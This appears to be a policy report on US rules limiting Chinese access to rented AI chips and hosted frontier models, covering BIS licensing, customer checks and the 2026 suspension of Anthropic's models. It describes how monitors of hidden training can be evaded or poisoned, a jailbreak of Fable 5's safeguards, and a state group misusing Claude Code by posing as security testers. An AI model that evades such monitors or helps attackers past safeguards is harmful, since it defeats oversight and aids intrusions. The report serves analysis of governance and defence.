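The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. It also seems to be the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because a B200 used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model. Preventing that depends on whether the data center's operator can tell what its tenant is running.

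### Five countries that need a licence for almost every buyer

Unlike section 744.24, the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to every advanced chip sent to those countries, regardless of its intended use or the size of the order. A supplier needs a licence to ship these chips to an operator in Kuala Lumpur even if the operator has no Chinese tenants, but needs one for an operator in Tokyo only if that operator serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

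BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with American investigators, according to National Law Review. It can add more countries, and has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. This gives governments a reason to supervise data centers themselves.

The monthly reports that exempt American buyers from the country requirement must list each party and its ultimate parent, the exact product, the quantity and its total processing performance (TPP). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Johor, but American companies that rent to Chinese tenants must still comply with section 744.24.

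### A data center in Johor with two Chinese tenants

Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor has owned 2,000 H200s since 2025. It rents 500 to a company in Shanghai and 400 to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Beijing. A Malaysian bank and a Korean game developer use the other 1,100.

The first tenant has access to 7.9 million TPP and the second to 6.3 million. Both count as Chinese, the second because its parent has its headquarters in Beijing. Each is below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. AnJie Broad considers it unsettled whether the operator should count each customer's computing power separately or add it together.

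The rule's introduction could support either counting each customer's chips separately or adding them together. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), one passage describes access for "an entity" in a D:5 country, and another in the same paragraph refers to "companies". The rule's purpose is to prevent the training of advanced models, which supports counting separately, because unrelated companies don't normally pool their chips. But the threshold describes what the data center provides, and if each customer had its own allowance, one site could serve twenty Chinese companies with 700 H100s each and never need a licence. Adding the chips together seems the more likely reading and is safer for the operator.

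On that reading, the Johor company has until February 17 to get a licence for its existing business. If it also orders 100 B200s for the Korean developer, its supplier will need a licence simply because the chips are going to Malaysia. That requirement wouldn't apply if an American company owned the operator, but the supplier would still need a licence under section 744.24. The section covers chips bound for a data center that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold, even if the new chips are for the Korean customer.

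Suppose instead that BIS reads the rule as counting each tenant separately, and the Shanghai company asks for 300 more H200s. Its total would rise to 800, or 12.7 million TPP. The operator would need a licence before giving the tenant access to the additional chips, even though they are already in the building.

The operator might try to use the recommender exemption if the Shanghai company only ranked videos. WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when the data center provides computing power only for such a system, so the operator could lose it once the other Chinese tenant trains a model. BIS could instead let the operator leave the 500 exempt chips out of its total. That makes more sense, since ranking videos doesn't become more dangerous when another company trains a model in the same building.

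### Whether BIS needed a new law

The main legal objection is that Congress gave BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but a rental is a service. The law firm WilmerHale sees an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and doubts whether the statute supports every part of the rule. Congressional supporters of the Remote Access Security Act weakened BIS's case by describing the bill, which the agency had backed, as an expansion of its authority.

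BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, and for new shipments it has a good argument. It has long required licences for goods intended for particular uses, such as missiles or supercomputers. A seller that ships 1,000 B200s to Malaysia is plainly exporting them, and BIS can ask how the buyer will use them.

The argument is weaker for a change of use, because nothing moves and the only new event is the rental. BIS can point out that export law has covered in-country transfers for years and that a change of use counts as one. But the more the argument relies on the rental, the closer BIS comes to regulating the service that it said in 2009 was outside its rules.

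The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. A data center that lawfully imported its chips in 2024 and has served the same Chinese tenant ever since has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition such an operator would be violating, so it is hard to say what the license would permit.

A court may never decide these questions. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal regulations, which leaves them with much narrower claims, such as that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers. FedEx made such a claim after BIS penalized it for carrying packages that broke export rules, and lost in 2022. AnJie Broad cites the case as a warning to shippers and other intermediaries, because the ruling allows BIS to penalize some kinds of assistance even if the company didn't know of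 the violation. Data-center operators also depend on BIS for their next shipment of chips, which gives them a strong reason not to sue.

### Rentals from before November 2026

BIS's new reading of its 2023 control covers data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and also cases in which a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser. The second category could matter for chips that an operator bought only after a Chinese tenant had signed up, as reportedly happened with INF Tech.

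Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past data centers "contestable", and BIS's guidance of May 2025 gives companies another argument against them. The guidance described training models for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible military use. If renting most of a data center to a Chinese company had required a licence since 2023, BIS would be expected to say so there, but it didn't. The omission doesn't disprove BIS's reading, since the guidance also covered customers that used less than half of a data center, but companies could not have learned of the requirement from it.

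Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) covers the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad. BIS had another opportunity to mention majority tenants in that guidance but did not. Less than six months later, it told companies to report themselves.

The Johor company would probably be safe under the older control, because its Chinese tenants use 45% of its chips. If it had 1,600 chips instead of 2,000, the same tenants would together use 56%, though neither would use half alone. BIS refers to a single primary user, so the company could argue that it had none. It would still have to decide whether to report itself under an interpretation that few people knew of before November.

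### Why data centers in Virginia are exempt

National Law Review traces the exemption for data centers on US soil to the rule's definitions. Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, and an in-country transfer can only take place in a foreign country. BIS could not easily have fixed this by changing a few words, because its approach depends on a chip moving abroad or being put to a different use there.

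A Chinese company's rental of 1,000 B200s in Johor needs a licence, while the same rental in Virginia generally doesn't. This is odd, because the location makes no difference to the resulting model. American authorities can more easily investigate a data center on their own soil and order it to cut off a tenant, which could justify the exemption. But this rule lacks the customer checks, proposed in 2024, that would have helped them identify whom to investigate.

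AnJie Broad mentions other restrictions that still apply in Virginia, including sanctions and limits on military uses, on what Americans may support and on the release of controlled software. It also notes that the Remote Access Security Act would cover chips inside the United States, so the bill would do more than settle the argument over BIS's authority.

### The first weeks

The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so most of the evidence concerns how companies are preparing. Zhipu's reported delays and the spare capacity in Asian data centers are the main signs that the rule has affected computing itself. In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

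AnJie Broad advises Chinese tenants to specify in their contracts what happens if a licence does not arrive, including how the provider will suspend the service and help move the work elsewhere. It expects Chinese chips to replace foreign ones and the effect of other countries' policies to fade. That will take years because Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's.

Some of the disruption is unrelated to Chinese tenants. The rule also tightened the checks on chip designers that use foreign factories, and Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify for the simpler "authorized" status. Those without individual approval face immediate difficulties.

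Companies can send comments until January 19, 2027, and BIS may change the rule in response. The February deadline matters more for China's computing power. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents is about 1,600 times the threshold. Most of that computing power seems to be at a few very large sites in Johor and Batam, so their operators can't avoid the rule by moving a few servers. BIS has promised to judge each application on its facts but hasn't said which facts would lead it to approve one.

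## What cloud providers can see, check and switch off

The remote-access rule works only if data centers know who rents their chips. Neither BIS nor a chip seller in California can see the customer accounts of an operator in Johor, so both rely on the information the operator collects and shares about its customers.

A cloud provider knows almost exactly how much computing power it has rented out. It is harder for the provider to tell what a customer uses that power for, and hardest to tell who ultimately benefits.

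### What a provider already records

Cloud companies keep detailed records to bill customers and run their machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with six providers to work out what these records contain and how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
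|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, bank card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job differently and probably more slowly |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
| Job | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

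Billing records are enough to check a tenant against BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator that rents 900 H100s to a tenant can calculate from the bill that the tenant has access to 14.2 million TPP. But the operator also has to know whether the tenant is Chinese, which it can only learn from identity records, and those are the easiest records to falsify.

A provider can also use billing records to calculate the most computing a tenant could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours of use. The tenant may have done less, or split the computing among several jobs.

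Cluster records help a provider distinguish a large training run from everyday use. A large run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. The chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic leaves the cluster. When a company serves a model to the public, the load rises and falls with the number of users, and requests arrive from the internet all day.

None of this reveals what the customer's work is for. A model that finds tumors in scans and one that finds vehicles in satellite images can run on the same software and draw power in the same way. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the customer's data. Providers promise not to do this without permission unless the law compels them or they need to fix a fault. Some also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields the customer's work even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope customers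 could one day use it to prove a single fact about a job, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else.

### How well tests can identify training

A government that wants to restrict training but not other uses needs more than billing records. In earlier research, classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

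Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested newer methods. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. A provider can collect them once a second without slowing the customer's work. An operator that controls the software could fake these readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead used a probe clamped around a chip's power cable.

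Both of these methods learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead gives the detector only recordings of permitted work and has it flag anything that looks different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether a single meter could cover a whole data center. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The method looks for that rhythm in the meter's readings.

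| Test | What it measures | Tested on | Result on undisguised work | Training caught under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 1,610 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | 23.4 hours on one H200 | At least 99.9% of training caught | At least 99.9% |
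| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data center | Simulated data | At least 96% of training caught | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |

The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising a training run slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise against the data-center meter didn't slow the chips, but in small-scale trials the developer needed about two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

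False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged 3.06% of jobs that were not training. If a provider ran 1,000 jobs and ten were secret training runs, the program would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A regulator could make the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

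On one chip, Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 758 H100s, just over BIS's threshold, would produce 86 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to watch a sample of chips, or wait until the monitor flagged many chips at once.

The operator could also contaminate with training the recordings of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 five-second snippets of training to the 340 snippets in those recordings, the monitor missed one of the disguised runs completely. That is a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recording, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording closely.

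Nobody has yet shown that the external sensors work in a real data center. Two of the studies used a single chip, and the third used simulated data. A whole-building meter would also react to any other job with a similar rhythm.

Better detection of training would be of limited help to BIS, because the November rule counts a Chinese tenant's chips whether they train a model or run one. The use matters only for the recommender exemption, and companies train recommender systems too, so detecting training does little to show whether the exemption applies.

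### A customer check from sign-up to cut-off

The idea of customer checks for cloud companies comes from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what such a check might involve. Suppose a Singapore company asks an operator in Johor for 900 H100s for six months to build a customer-service chatbot.

The first reason to look closely at the order is that 900 H100s exceed the threshold. The operator asks for proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of the directors. It checks these against Singapore's company register and the US Entity List and sanctions lists.

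The operator then traces the owners. The register shows that a Cayman Islands company holds 40% of the shares. The operator asks who owns that company and learns that an investor in Shenzhen owns half of it, which gives her an indirect stake of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. American rules on company ownership define a "beneficial owner" as someone who exercises substantial control or owns at least 25%, so a form based on that definition could leave her out. BIS wants data centers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China, with no minimum. The operator should therefore know about her stake, even though it may not make the company Chinese.

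The operator also asks what the chips are for and whether the customer will rent them on to anyone else. Egan and Heim list some warning signs:

- The customer can't explain where its money comes from.
- Its directors or senior managers have posts at research institutions in a country of concern.
- It signs in from internet addresses there.
- It sends large amounts of data there or receives them.

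An honest Singapore start-up with engineers in Shanghai could show several of these signs, so they are reasons to ask questions but not proof of wrongdoing.

If the operator accepts the customer, it keeps the paperwork, which its chip supplier will need to see, and then watches for changes. A customer that said it would run a chatbot but uses its chips at full capacity for weeks with little outside traffic is probably training a model. The operator should also check again if the customer changes owner or asks for more chips.

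The operator can close the account, pause one job or reduce the number of chips at any time. But closing an account doesn't recover anything the tenant has already downloaded. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a tenant that loses access in the tenth week of a twelve-week run may have a nearly finished model to continue training elsewhere.

Banks took a long time to make such checks work. US banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. By 2022, American financial companies were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on preventing financial crime. Egan and Heim expected a scheme for cloud companies to be much cheaper, because it would cover only the few customers that use as much computing as it took to train GPT-4. BIS's threshold is far lower, so the rule covers many more customers.

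### Where the checks fail

A provider may know its customer well but not know who uses the chips, because when the customer is a reseller, the provider's records list only the reseller. For example, Datasection's direct customer was a Tokyo company, but the user was reportedly Tencent. Asking customers about subtenants helps only if they answer truthfully or the provider can check their answers.

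Companies can also split an order among several providers so that each sees only a small customer, a tactic banks call structuring. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that if a company can divide a job among ten clusters, a government may have to set its threshold ten times lower to catch it. They add that with a lower threshold, providers would have to compare payment details and patterns of use across many accounts, and most of those affected would be researchers and ordinary businesses.

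Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with sites exchanging results only once every 38 minutes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have used such methods across continents for models of up to 10 billion weights, and governments could lose the ability to spot the largest training runs within a decade if the methods keep improving. Such progress is far from certain, since the largest open-weight models have about a hundred times as many weights.

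Providers could detect more split orders by sharing information about customers. But they are competitors, and Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may limit what they can tell each other.

Some providers don't hold the necessary records. A company that only leases data center space and power to customers with their own servers can measure how much electricity they use, but has no reason to log what their chips do. Cloud companies in the United States hold better records, but the law has not required them to use those records to find Chinese customers. CSET pointed out in 2023 that they had no duty to record where customers were or which chips those customers could access. The 2024 proposal for identity checks would have changed part of that, but never took effect.

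These weaknesses matter less for the biggest rentals known so far. Indosat knew that it was renting to INF Tech, and DayOne almost certainly knows which customer provides most of its revenue. These tenants didn't need to hide because renting seemed lawful. A provider that checked honestly would identify most of them, though some may try harder to hide now that the rule is in effect.

### Three companies that could do the checking

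An American cloud company is probably the most dependable enforcer. It can see a customer's account and close it, and its large US business depends on good relations with the US government. Oracle gave up its lease with Tencent after officials merely expressed concern.

A foreign data center operator can see as much as a US cloud provider and act as fast, but it has less reason to. The Chinese tenant may be its main source of income, and the US government influences it mainly by controlling its next shipment of chips. An operator that already has all the chips it wants for the next few years can be less careful.

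The chip seller is in the worst position to know who is using the chips. Nvidia doesn't see the tenants' accounts and can't close them. Under the November rule, it has to vouch for its customer's customers using documents that the data center provides. It can visit, as it did with Megaspeed, and refuse to sell more chips. Tang and Tran write that Nvidia has software that can detect which country some of its newest chips are in, but can't use it to switch them off. They describe early versions of this technology as accurate to a few hundred miles. That might be enough to show that a chip is in Shanghai rather than Malaysia, but it wouldn't identify who is using a chip in Johor.

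One advantage Nvidia has is that almost every operator wants its chips. This year it has more than halved the number of Asian companies that may buy them, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The Financial Times reports that operators must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, which suggests that Nvidia also wants to influence whom they serve.

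It is unclear how firm that condition is, since Nvidia reportedly gave it only verbally. According to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, The Information calls it guidance and not yet a hard rule. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* quotes an Nvidia statement on the report that seems at odds with the condition, since it praises a US policy of encouraging cloud providers "to win business everywhere they can".

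The condition would also be loose. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times BIS's threshold. If the 51% is a share of revenue, as TechRadar describes it, an operator could meet the condition by selling ordinary web hosting to local banks while renting all its advanced chips to Chinese developers.

Nvidia's 51% figure is close to the majority-use test in BIS's older control. Nvidia may have chosen it with that test in mind, but it hasn't explained the number. Nvidia reportedly looks at an operator's whole business, while BIS looks at a single data center.

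BIS has to supervise all of these companies, and it may not have the staff. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that hardware controls had already stretched BIS thin. Since then, BIS has taken on license applications for advanced chips going to non-American companies in five more countries, monthly reports on shipments to American companies there, and applications from data centers with Chinese tenants. For comparison, the Treasury bureau that oversees customer checks at banks had a 2024 budget of $229 million, including money for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim.

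Enforcement can also be slow. The Commerce Department took about two years from the start of its inquiry to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The criminal investigation may explain part of the delay. But many rentals don't need to last that long, since a large training run takes only weeks or months.

### Leaving access open in order to watch

Some people argue that the United States learns more by letting Chinese companies rent its chips than by cutting them off. Tan explains how this could work. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, but they technically can. American agencies could learn the size and timing of a Chinese developer's training runs, and perhaps what the resulting models can do. Nobody outside the government knows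 how valuable this information would be.

One objection is that a provider that inspects a customer's work for an intelligence agency breaks the promise of privacy it makes to all its customers. Customers can also use confidential computing, which would leave the agency with little more than the size and timing of their jobs.

The practice could also damage trust in American clouds. Foreign banks, hospitals and governments would have reason to leave if they thought US agencies were reading their work. Tang and Tran say that customer checks can raise other countries' fears of espionage and encourage them to build their own computing capacity. Governments that worry about sharing customers' identities would worry more about sharing their work.

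The most practical objection is that Chinese companies seem to rent mostly where American agencies can see less. The known rentals are in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan, largely from operators that aren't American. The surveillance power Tan describes covers US cloud companies, so American agencies would have learned little through it by allowing the Johor rentals. The Oracle site in Batam is an exception if its tenants are Chinese.

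The November rule could change this by accident. It makes renting computing power harder in Johor but does not restrict it in Virginia, so Chinese developers may move to data centers where American agencies can watch them most easily. The United States would then be able to monitor them, as supporters of open access want, but the developers would keep the computing power that the rule is meant to deny them.

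Governments can also learn about Chinese AI development without secret surveillance. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese cloud access and preferred to have providers report high-risk customers, so that the government had this information before deciding what to restrict. Licensing can also provide some of it, since an operator that wants permission to keep serving ByteDance will presumably have to tell BIS how many chips it provides and what they are for.

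## How companies and governments withhold hosted models

The developer of a hosted model has more control over its customers than a data center operator does. Every request goes through the developer's own software, which can refuse a single question or block a whole account. Deciding whom to refuse is harder, because a developer usually sees an email address, a payment card and an IP address, none of which proves who is using the model or for whom.

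### Four ways to choose the users

The simplest way to withhold a hosted model is to block users by country. OpenAI publishes a list of the places it serves, and China isn't on it, but for some time developers there could use its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them to say it would block traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9. Such blocks rely mainly on internet addresses, so a user in Shanghai can often get past them by connecting through a server in another country. Some Chinese companies didn't need to, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and kept serving eligible business customers in China after the cut-off.

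In September 2025 Anthropic began blocking companies based on who owned them. It already did not offer its models in China, but Chinese companies had been reaching them through subsidiaries abroad. The new terms barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operated. Anthropic argued that China could legally compel such customers to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

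Neither block does much to stop a state that is willing to lie. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The group posed as a security firm doing authorized tests, and Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.

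A developer can also limit access to partners it chooses. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes how Anthropic first showed the model to a small group of industry partners, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before attackers had an equally capable tool. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and by Cody's count the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws before the events of June. At least one foreign government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, also had access and tested how well the model could attack a corporate network.

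The White House reportedly opposed widening access to the model, partly for security reasons and partly because more demand might strain the government's own use of it. Claw Times attributes this to The Wall Street Journal by way of The Verge, so the account is third-hand. If it is right, the US government was already influencing who got access two months before it used any legal power over a hosted model.

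The US government tried a fourth method, sorting users by nationality, in June 2026. Each method shuts out different people:

| Customer | Block by location | Block by ownership | Block by nationality | Chosen partners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company in Shanghai | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Served | Refused | Refused | Refused |
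| A Canadian engineer at a company in Ohio | Served | Served | Refused | Refused, unless the company is a partner |
| An American freelancer living in Shanghai | Refused | Served | Served | Refused |

Only a block by nationality can deny a model to one employee of an American company while allowing a colleague to use it. It is also the hardest kind of block to carry out, because software companies rarely have a reason to ask users for a passport.

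### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The most important protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to make a successful "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, less dangerous. A minor jailbreak gets the user an answer from inside the margin, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of attacks.

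Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers helped Anthropic probe these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the report seriously.

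At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the central passage from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the United States. Because the order also covered destinations, it was wider than a ban by nationality. Read literally, it could have applied to an American using Fable 5 in Paris.

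Anthropic switched off both models that night for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running. It later explained that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

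Asking each user for a passport would not have been enough, because many people use a model through tools their employer has built on the API, without opening an account with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the restriction could extend to foreign staff who reach the model indirectly, and to automated systems that route requests to it. If an Ohio company had built Fable 5 into its sales software, Anthropic would have seen only the company, which would have had to find out which employees were Canadian and keep their requests away from the model.

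### The talks and the two reversals

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived, first online and then at the Commerce Department on June 15. They reviewed the report with officials and with Amazon.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

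The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while the public model remained unavailable. That order makes sense if the government trusted its own judgment of named customers more than it trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the order altogether on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

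In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
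- staff and computing power for joint testing and research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of it resulted from the order. But by the end of June, the government had a tighter safeguard and a larger role in future releases.

### What the government asked of OpenAI

While Fable 5 was off, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

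OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it announced the model in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), giving access to a small group of trusted partners and planning a wide release in the coming weeks. In the same announcement it objected to the arrangement, saying that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad and should not become the default.

It isn't clear who chose the partners. Axios calls them government-approved, while OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government.

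Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary. The company is not known to have received a licence order, and its talks with officials began before Anthropic's shutdown. But when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on June 24, Anthropic's two best models were offline under an order from Lutnick, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

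An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, appeared in Congress in July, a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

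### A licence requirement for one company

The letter of June 12 was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or consult the public first, and the requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first known use of one against a particular AI model.

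Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

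The first ground fits the worry about hacking but not the scope of the order. Chinese military intelligence might well want a model that finds software flaws, but that doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a user in Toronto. The government's best answer is that a Chinese officer could sign up from Toronto under a false identity, much as the attackers who used Claude Code posed as a security firm. But the officer could use an American account in the same way, and the order let Anthropic serve Americans at home.

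The second ground raises a procedural question. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that no interagency review took place, and that letters of this kind don't need the sign-off that licences do. His testimony answers the question better for the military-intelligence ground than for the second ground.

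### Whether answering a question is an export

American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer in San Francisco studies controlled chip designs, the employer may need the same licence it would need to send the designs to India.

Neither idea fits a hosted model easily, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

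| What counts as the export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly the developer's own foreign staff | Customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who would get such answers | The order covered whole models and named no type of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

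The government has a strong legal case for controlling the model's weights, since anyone who has them can run the model. But controlling them would not have restricted the public's use of the model, and it might have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter exempted those employees for Mythos 5, so he gave up early on restricting the people over whom his legal claim was strongest.

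The argument that the models' answers are exports has some support in the regulations, which define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and which cover some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner the information needed to complete such a tool, that answer might be an export even if access to the model was not. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To ban all of them, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate hacking answers from the rest, which Anthropic denied. The letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

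The remaining issue is access itself, and BIS's old advice on remote use counts against the order on that point. Fable 5 users see only the model's answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology doesn't "release" it, because it doesn't reveal anything.

The government could reply that a ban on handing over the weights achieves little on its own, because rivals can copy much of what makes a model valuable through distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers distill its models.

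The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which people can hardly read. Skilled engineers can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, a model's answers shouldn't each count as a release of the model just because someone could use them to copy it. The analogy is good but imperfect, because the exception for object code is written into the regulations, while nobody had hosted models in mind when BIS wrote them.

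Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for publicly available software. But its best argument is that customers never receive the model, which makes it hard to say that Anthropic has widely distributed it.

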